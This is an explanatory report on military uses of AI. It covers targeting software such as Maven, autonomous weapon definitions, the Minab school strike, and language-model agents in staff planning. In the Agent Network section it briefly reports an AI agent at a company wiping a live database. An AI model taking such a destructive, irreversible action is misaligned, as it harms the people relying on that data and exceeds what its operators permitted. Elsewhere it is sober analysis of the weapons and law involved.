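# Military Uses of AI, Human Control of Weapons, and Self-Improving Systems in Defence

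## How armed forces decide on a strike, and where AI enters

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that does work armed forces once gave to trained people: reading satellite images, translating intercepted calls, predicting when an engine will fail, or steering a drone after its radio link drops. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey these uses and argue that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. For example, a facial-recognition tool may be biased by how people look, while a tool that transcribes radio traffic has little of that problem but may flag a harmless local expression as a threat.

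Most of the public argument concerns a small part of this range: software that helps choose what to attack, and weapons that can pick a target after launch. A newer worry is that AI able to speed up AI research could upset the balance between rival states. Both subjects are easier to follow with some knowledge of how armed forces decide on a strike.

### The targeting cycle

US doctrine divides a strike on a fleeting target into six steps, known as the targeting cycle or kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a hypothetical case, an army hides a truck in woodland with a ballistic missile on board. The truck drives to a clearing, fires and is gone within half an hour. The opposing force wants to destroy the truck before it fires.

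It first has to find the launcher. A radar satellite sends down hundreds of images, one of which shows a long vehicle on a forest track. Analysts used to go through such images one at a time. An image-recognition model, trained on labelled pictures of vehicles, can make the first pass in seconds, marking and scoring every shape that resembles a launcher. An analyst gets an alert only when a score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. A high threshold may cause the launcher to be missed, while a low one produces too many false alerts from vehicles such as timber lorries.

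To *fix* a target means to establish what it is and exactly where it is. A commander diverts a camera drone to the track; meanwhile, a listening post has picked up a short radio burst from the same valley. Software can compare these reports and estimate whether they concern one vehicle or two. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial platform that combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data in this way.

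Then the truck moves off, and the force must *track* it. Software follows its shape from frame to frame and hands it over from one sensor to the next. Suppose the truck passes under a motorway bridge alongside two others, and all three come out on the other side. The software may then follow the wrong one, and the dot on the commander's screen would look the same.

In the fourth step, confusingly also called *target*, a commander decides whether to act on a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider attacking a particular person, object or place. Staff officers, often with a military lawyer, ask whether the launcher is a lawful target, who lives nearby, which weapon could reach it in time and who has the authority to approve the strike. Software can produce the nomination, rank the available weapons by flight time and estimate the blast area. The commander then approves, refuses or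 asks for another look.

To *engage* is to carry out the attack. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates will miss a launcher that has since moved 300 metres. A newer weapon can carry a camera and a recognition model and correct its course in the final seconds, even after jamming has cut it off from its operator. Wood and colleagues use the industry term "last mile" autonomy for this.

Last, the force has to *assess* the result by judging what the weapon hit and with what effect. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike, but it may do badly at telling a burnt-out launcher from a burnt-out decoy. The force uses this damage assessment to decide whether to strike again, and engineers may also use it as data to improve the search for the next launcher.

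AI can assist at every step. It can most easily replace people in steps such as finding and tracking, where the work is mostly processing large amounts of data. At the fourth step, software can make the proposal and leave the approval to a commander. If the software also gives the approval, and a weapon acts on it, the system belongs to a different category.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

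A decision-support system is software that gathers data and makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. Wood and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the decision rules by hand; today developers mostly train them on large amounts of data. A current example is the Maven Smart System, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) uses to turn sensor data into target lists.

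Two definitions of an autonomous weapon system dominate the debate. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies the term to a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, defined it in 2021 as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches on or launches such a weapon, it triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user therefore does not choose, and may not even know, the particular target or the precise time and place of the attack.

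The two definitions cover much the same drones and missiles, but the American one focuses on what the machine can do without an operator and the Red Cross's on what the user no longer knows. A landmine arguably fits the Red Cross definition, since it goes off when something matches a very crude profile (weight on a plate), but the Pentagon excludes mines from its directive.

The directive also leaves out autonomous systems that are not weapons, and that matters more here. Suppose that software at headquarters puts the launcher at the top of a target list, an officer approves the target, and a guided missile destroys it. The directive governs the missile but not the list, though the list may have done more to determine what the missile hit.

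Wood and colleagues think the particular danger of target-nominating software is that people hand over a grave decision while formally keeping it. With weapons that have only "last mile" autonomy, they worry mainly about how reliable and predictable the weapon is, and how likely it is to hit the wrong object. This distinction is fair for narrow weapons but holds less well as weapons become more autonomous, because a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a valley for six hours has also handed over a good deal of judgement.

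### In, on and out of the loop

A more common way to sort these systems is by the person's role in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and no one can intervene.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The directive's glossary defines supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, which speakers tend to leave out when they offer "a human on the loop" as reassurance.

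One armed drone, sent after the launcher, can fit all of these descriptions:

| How the operator uses the drone | Loop label | Pentagon category | Autonomous under the Red Cross definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks this launcher on the video feed; the drone homes in on it | In | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Lets the drone pick a launcher and attack, but watches and can call it off | On | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
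| Sends the drone to search an area without a radio link and attack whatever matches a launcher profile | Out of | Autonomous | Yes |

The airframe, camera and explosive charge are identical in every row. The rows differ only in a software setting or an order. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which the arms company Anduril has marketed as having an "operator on the loop" and which can reportedly run the whole mission by itself. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The label depends on how an army uses the drone as much as on the drone itself, and an army can change how it uses the drone overnight.

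Timing can also change how a drone is classified. Suppose the operator marks the launcher and the enemy then jams the link. The drone continues towards a target that a person chose, so it remains semi-autonomous. If the jamming starts before the operator has marked a target, and the drone's software selects the launcher itself, the drone is an autonomous weapon for that attack.

A harder case arises when an operator selects a "specific target group", as the directive allows. The group must be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class, such as every tank of one model. A scenario in Just Security has a brigade send a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt them down one by one.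 If the targets were three launchers instead, a drone that found a launcher under the trees might be unable to tell whether it was one of the three the operator chose or a fourth that nobody had seen. The directive does not specify how tight a group has to be.

The loop labels also don't show how the person chose the target. An officer who studied the launcher for an hour and one who accepted a machine's nomination in ten seconds are both in the loop. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category requires an operator to select the target, but it sets no minimum time for the choice and applies whether or not software suggested the target. A decision-support system and a semi-autonomous weapon used together can therefore come close to the third row of the table while keeping the label of the first.

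### What the law asks of the attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. Its fullest written rules on attacks are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol, though it accepts versions of the duties below. These duties fall on states and people, not on weapons, so legal arguments about autonomous weapons concern what the people who build, launch and command them could foresee and control.

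*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the fighters and military objects. The missile launcher is a lawful target and the timber lorry is not. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest mistake is not automatically a breach. This leaves open the question of when it is reasonable to rely on a recognition score of 0.8.

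*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian death, injury and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the launcher has stopped beside a clinic, destroying it brings a large advantage when its missile is minutes from being fired at a city, but a smaller one when its rack is empty, and the same blast may then be unlawful. Software can count the buildings and estimate the casualties, but there is no agreed formula for deciding from those numbers whether the harm is excessive. Whether a machine could ever make that judgement is one of the oldest disputes about autonomous weapons.

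*Precautions in attack* are the practical steps that the attacker must take where feasible: verify the target, choose a weapon and a moment that spare civilians, give warning if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts change. A commander might wait three minutes for the launcher to clear a village. The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet with a weapon that has lost its communications link, because an order to abort cannot reach it. The attacker then has to rely on limits on time and area that were set in the weapon beforehand.

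### Three meanings of "recursive"

Writers on military AI use the word "recursive" for three different processes, and the launcher helps to separate them.

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs shape the data it later receives. For example, an image model flags a possible launcher in a northern valley, so commanders send more drones there. The drones bring back more pictures of the valley, which lead to more detections, including false ones. The next map then shows the north as the enemy's favourite hiding place, even though nobody has altered the model.

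Some systems are retrained on combat data. After a month of strikes, for example, engineers collect the footage, label which shapes turned out to be launchers and train a new version. This changes the model itself, though people choose the data and decide when to release the result. The Pentagon plans for such retraining in its directive, which requires tests to confirm that the algorithms of AI-enabled weapons can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Retraining can also preserve an error. If damage assessment recorded a decoy as a destroyed launcher, the next version will have learned to identify similar decoys as launchers.

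The remaining sense is AI that helps to build better AI. An AI system writes code, and proposes and runs experiments, to develop a more capable successor, which then does the same work better. When this process repeats, it is called recursive self-improvement. Whether the rounds speed up or gradually stop depends on how much further progress each gain in capability produces, which researchers try to model as the returns to research.

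Feedback loops and retraining concern systems in the field, whereas recursive self-improvement concerns AI research and would reach an army through the models that research produces. Loose definitions add to the confusion between the two. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that includes a system's capacity to "improve its own behaviour". A launcher detector that gets better with more training pictures meets that criterion, though it is far from being able to design its own successor.

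### "Super intelligence" as an official label

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added confusion to American documents by telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order, whose Section 3 gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that law as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. This clearly includes the model that picks out launchers in satellite images.

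Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out the conflict at once. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order changes no statute. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact.

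The label "super intelligence" (SI) has spread quickly through the armed forces. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that the Navy ordered its staff to use it in operation orders and wargame documents as well as on websites. In November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its existing programmes continued unchanged. A Pentagon paper on "SI-enabled targeting" may therefore describe only an image classifier and a ranked list.

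## From sensor data to target lists

Maven Smart System, the American decision-support system, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. Project Maven is a broad programme that includes models for recognising vehicles and buildings in images, while Maven Smart System is the platform on which soldiers see what those models have marked and act on it. News reports often use the two names interchangeably. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the platform and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

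### How the platform builds a list

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the platform data from 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since, according to CSIS. A strike can draw on drone video, satellite radar, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents, which analysts once had to gather from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Analysts also have more images than they can review. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

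When an image-recognition model detects a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, with a label that an analyst can confirm or reject. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the models had identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that they did worse outside the deserts that dominated their training data. Newer models have presumably improved, but CSIS gives no current figure. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University, describes how soldiers of the same corps noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed. They could report the problem directly to the developers, who were revising the software in 90-day cycles.

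The platform then fuses the sources, which in practice means showing them together on one map. An officer who sees a single symbol on that map may not realise that the reports behind it could concern several vehicles.

A launcher spotted this way enters the target list when a user selects the yellow box and nominates what is inside. Fixed sites such as barracks and radar stations usually come from intelligence databases that analysts have compiled over many years, and planners load those records in bulk before a campaign. These nominations may involve no image recognition, in which case their accuracy depends on how recently and how well someone checked the record. Language models, covered in the next section, help to summarise reports and rank candidate targets.

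An algorithm proposes aircraft, missiles or guns for each target and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that the software also considers weapon stocks and past performance against similar targets, and that it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The legal claim deserves some caution because Palantir's list of baseline capabilities, which CSIS reproduces, does not include legal evaluation, although the list is not exhaustive.

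The request then goes up the chain of command inside the same program. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that DefenseScoop reported. He didn't say how long they have to decide. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If twenty people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

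After the strike, users watch the result through the same drone and satellite feeds, and the platform can store their damage assessments. Aaron McLean, a national security analyst, told CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that algorithms now assess damage "nearly instantly". A fast assessment of damage to a building doesn't establish who was inside it.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

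Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. That growth is close to Palantir's claim, reported by CSIS, that the number doubles every six months. Most users probably never choose a target. The Pentagon is rolling the system out to the National Guard Bureau, among others, and its AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Funding has also grown, and CSIS reports a 2027 budget request of $2.3 billion, shared with a related battle-management platform.

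Probasco provides the best-known measure of how Maven Smart System affects targeting. Using the system, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the exercises in which the corps developed the system.

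This is a real gain in efficiency, but it comes from exercises, in which units worked up from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets with no civilians living nearby. Probasco set out to explain how the Army built the system, and the study does not compare how often the two cells picked the wrong object. The finding has since changed as others repeated it. Tech Brew turned it into a claim about a war, writing that AI "apparently" cut the staff needed for target identification in Iran to about 20.

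CSIS also says that Maven Smart System speeds up decisions without losing analytical rigour. It reasons that people can check the labels on the same screen. That shows checking is possible, but people have to catch many errors when the force is looking for something rare.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose there are 10,000 vehicles in a region, and 100 of them are missile launchers. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so only about a third (32%) of the 293 alarms that analysts receive are right. Even a 2% error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones here, because other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1. Statisticians call the share of launchers among all vehicles, here 1%, the base rate.

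The same calculation is easier to follow using odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. A launcher is 47.5 times as likely as another vehicle to set off the detector (95% divided by 2%), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 47.5, to about 0.48 to 1. This corresponds to the same probability of about one-third.

A second sensor, perhaps a receiver that detects launch crews' radios, could then check the flagged vehicles. If it is exactly as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first one's, a second alarm multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 47.5 again, to about 23 to 1. About 90 launchers and four other vehicles remain on the list, so 96% of the alarms are right, but the second check misses five more launchers.

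That improvement depends heavily on the errors being independent. They would not be independent if a tenth, or half, of the vehicles that fooled the camera were decoys with radios in them, and so were certain to fool the receiver too.

| Check | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Second sensor, independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
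| Second sensor, a tenth of the false alarms shared | 90 | 23 | 79% |
| Second sensor, half of the false alarms shared | 90 | 101 | 47% |

Sensors and other sources can fail together for many reasons. Enemies build decoys to fool more than one sensor. Two cameras may look through the same dust, two models may have learned from the same mislabelled pictures, and two intelligence reports may come from the same informant. Similarly, if five officers approve a target after reading the same database entry, their approvals are closer to one check than to five.

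The figures in this example are invented, and nobody outside the armed forces can replace them with real ones for Maven. To work out how likely a yellow box is to mark a real launcher, a commander needs the detector's hit rate, its false-alarm rate in that terrain, and some idea of how many launchers are there.

### The war against Iran

The United States first used Maven Smart System on a very large scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 under the name Operation Epic Fury. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week. Central Command confirmed that it was using AI tools to manage the data. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the operation had "leveraged" Maven Smart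 System for those strikes, according to Breaking Defense.

These are counts of what the United States struck, and accounts differ on how many of the targets AI had proposed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used the system to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" on the first day. They link to the Washington Post, but the Post's unnamed sources, according to The Decoder, spoke of "hundreds" of suggested targets. CSIS writes only that the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, Pentagon officials said in a sworn statement for a lawsuit over data centres that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a role in strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

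The weaker version is safer because the Pentagon hasn't disclosed how many target nominations began with a machine, how many were rejected by people, or how many turned out to be wrong. It has confirmed that it used Maven and how many targets it hit.

Planners had prepared the opening target list before the war, so the first-day figure also doesn't show how fast AI finds targets. If the United States struck 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 in 38 days, it averaged about 325 a day after the first. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, published in the Los Angeles Times, describes officials being told to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Staff had needed hours to prepare proposed lists in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took several minutes with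 Maven.

### The school at Minab

One entry on that list was a site in Minab, a town in southern Iran. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school there. No American targeting error this century has killed more children. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a toll of over 170.

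The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and US intelligence had listed the whole site as a military facility. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch with play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the entry that planners used was not updated.

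Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to the inquiry, Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post article, also described a probable intelligence error. Later accounts have added to the finding about outdated data, and none has overturned it.

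AI's role is much less settled. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports its sources' view that people were at fault. It adds that people reviewing the target with the old information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite photographs with earlier ones. Officials involved in the inquiry later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

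A third account is hard to reconcile with the second. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. If staff saw warnings and went ahead anyway, they were not simply relying on software to catch the error. Both accounts could still be true, since the alerts may have been in a different program from Maven, or one group may have dismissed them while another assumed that no alert meant no problem. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some.

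A person or an office had classified the school as a barracks years earlier, and that classification passed into the software unchanged. No public evidence suggests that an image-recognition model misidentified the building. The same kind of error happened before this software existed. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new address. The speed with which an old database record could become a recommended target for the first day seems to be new at Minab, as does the belief among some staff that the software was checking such records.

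Most of the people who might have checked the site independently were gone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the inquiry's officials said it was unclear whether one would have raised questions. A review would at least have had a different starting point, because these teams map the civilians around a target, while the other reviewers were working from a record that listed the site as military.

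Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a breach of the duty to take feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It wrote that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". The mission made the same war crime finding about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people on the same day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's 18-page report is not binding.

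The Pentagon opened its full inquiry in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October the department planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Congress is considering a provision to force its release. The public does not yet know who approved the strike, whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the site, or whether software ranked the site highly enough to put it on the first day's list. CBS News could not establish whether Claude, the language model in Maven at the time, had any part in the strike.

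### Gaza, Ukraine and China

The dispute over Israel's systems is about targeting people as well as places. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one AI system could produce about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. The system is reportedly the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures for attack.

Lavender identifies individuals as potential targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and accepted an error rate of about 10%. The officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

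If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. That is a much higher share of correct alarms than the launcher detector's, but it depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source told the magazine that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used the same loose label, they would have counted some of the system's mistakes as correct.

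The Israeli army denies much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and the army has not released figures that would show which account is right. The difference between a database that officers search for names and a machine that produces them may be smaller than the army implies. It matters more whether anyone made a fresh judgement about each person, and the officers and the army disagree about that.

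Ukraine uses recognition software mostly to find military equipment. Its Delta system, much like Maven, puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map. The defence ministry said in 2024 that its recognition software, Avengers, was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though these detections may include decoys and repeat sightings of the same tank. It is easier to recognise a tank than to tell whether someone belongs to an armed group, and few civilians remain along much of the front, so a success rate in Ukraine is weak evidence of how well a similar model would work in a crowded city.

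Public evidence about China is mostly about plans. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes the concept of "multi-domain precision warfare", in which AI and large data sets help find weak points in an opponent's forces so that China can strike them. This is an American reading of Chinese intentions. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to compare with the others.

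### Whether faster targeting spares civilians

Defenders of these systems make a reasonable argument that they reduce civilian deaths in war. People make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misidentified the driver of a car. A system that shows data from every source on one map might reveal a family next to a target. Former Pentagon officials told CBS News that AI can help the military war-game its options and reduce casualties. If software does the tedious sorting, analysts also have more time for difficult cases.

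There is little evidence for the claim. Testing it would require comparing the rate of civilian harm per strike with and without the software, under similar rules and in similar terrain. The exercises with the 18th Airborne Corps measured efficiency, CSIS gives no error rates, and the Pentagon's statements about Iran concern how much it hit and how quickly. Minab doesn't refute the claim either, because it is one strike, and old intelligence, staff cuts and a demand for speed all contributed to it.

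Faster targeting can also increase the total number of mistaken strikes, even if the error rate falls. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the United States could strike in a day. If the number of strikes rose tenfold and the error rate halved, there would be five times as many mistakes. The error rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the total the same. A supporter could answer that a faster campaign may save lives by ending a war sooner, but this is a claim about strategy that would have to be shown for each war.

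Much depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Before the attack on Iran, the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who looked for civilians. As a modest test of the optimistic case, the Pentagon could run Palantir's new review function on the target list it used on 28 February, have people check the results against current images, and publish how many entries should not have been on the list.

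## Language models in planning and crisis advice

During the war against Iran, Maven used Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic. A language model is an AI system trained on text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write drafts. The Decoder describes the war as the first in which the US military used such software on a large scale to select targets and plan strikes.

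Planning software is much older than language models. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the United States developed a program in the late 1980s to work out how to move troops and supplies. A program of that kind needs its data in fixed fields and solves only the problem it was written for. But an officer can give a language model an order, a weather report and an untidy spreadsheet, and ask in ordinary English how they affect tomorrow's flights.

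In a military system, a language model can summarise reports, answer questions about classified files and draft alternative plans, which military staff call courses of action. If developers connect it to other programs, such as a map or a route planner, it becomes a software agent, which breaks a task into steps, calls a program when needed and uses the result in the next step.

### From a prompt to a staff decision

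Suppose a drone has found the missile launcher under trees beside a river, and the commander wants it destroyed before dark. A staff officer types a prompt asking for three ways to do this that keep aircraft away from enemy air defences and leave a nearby bridge standing.

The model's training data contains nothing about that day's fighting, so the software around it searches the databases the officer is allowed to use and adds what it finds to the prompt. This may include the commander's written intent, the forecast and a list of units within range. If the search misses the latest report on air defences, the model will base its plan on the old one.

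An agent calls other programs for information. A route planner returns a flight time, a weapons database gives the chance that a given missile will destroy a launcher, and a map shows the buildings around it. These results are more reliable than what the model would produce on its own, but the agent can still look up the wrong missile.

The model uses all this text to draft three courses of action, each with a unit, a time, supporting aircraft and a list of risks. Some products also supply the evidence. ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* describes agents that compare sources, mark uncertainty and let planners question the results. This description comes from the company that sells the product, which US special forces used in a 2026 exercise.

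The staff then check the drafts. A weapons officer crosses out one plan because its missile can't find the target through cloud, a lawyer asks about a farmhouse, and an intelligence officer confirms that the launcher hasn't moved. They take the two remaining plans to the commander, who either picks one for the staff to turn into orders or asks for more work.

In this case, people set the question and made the choice, but the model largely determined which plans the commander saw. Checking three drafts for errors won't reveal a better plan that the model never produced. One easy precaution is for an officer to sketch a plan before reading the model's.

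### GenAI.mil and the models inside Maven

Pentagon staff can use commercial language models for unclassified work through GenAI.mil, a platform launched in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini; ChatGPT and Grok were available by the end of August 2026. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, has begun moving its search tool for defence policy documents to the platform.

Use of AI at the Pentagon has grown very quickly. In 2025 a senior official said that fewer than 50,000 of its three million staff used any AI at work, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Siegel's *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions* reports that the same official later gave an increase of about 1.42 million users in a year, or 1,775%, which implies a total of roughly 1.5 million. This figure counts people rather than work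 done, and covers more than GenAI.mil.

Users' accounts are mixed. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes one official who refuses to look at any document that staff haven't run through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and says that 20 minutes' work there would take four hours on government systems. The second official also complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, although the platform's trainers had been teaching sailors to build them in July.

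For classified work, which uses separate systems, the Pentagon relied on Claude until a contract dispute with Anthropic led it to look for replacements. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) announced deals in May with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September, and that the work in Maven had moved "months ago".

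Vincent reports that Michael said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had an interest in the switch going well and cited no test of accuracy. Users can easily notice speed but may miss a subtly worse summary of an intelligence file. A new model can also respond differently to prompts that staff had refined on the old one, so test results for Maven with Claude don't automatically apply to Maven with another model.

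### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as contributors, and the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners. It states that the tool does not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the first uses, which could mean anything from predicting where a launcher will move to nominating it as a target.

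A chatbot produces nothing until an officer asks it a question. Agent Network scans continuously, so it also helps determine which events reach a commander and when. An officer who receives an alert with three strike options attached may start by comparing the options instead of asking whether the event calls for a strike.

In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), Illia Pashkov, who runs a company in the field, says he has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also describes a company whose agent wiped a live database. The Pentagon promises to test Agent Network rigorously but has published no results.

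### How good the plans are

In 2025, the US Air Force ran the most informative public tests, three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast in the first experiment without adding mistakes.

In the second, six companies and an in-house team had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best available weapon against a target. The developers watched crews do the job unaided before writing their software. The Air Force compared crews working with and without the tools. In the third, American, Canadian and British personnel faced broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship.

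| Experiment and measure | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2, quality | No percentage published | "On par" with people, according to the Air Force |
| DASH 3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3, usable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

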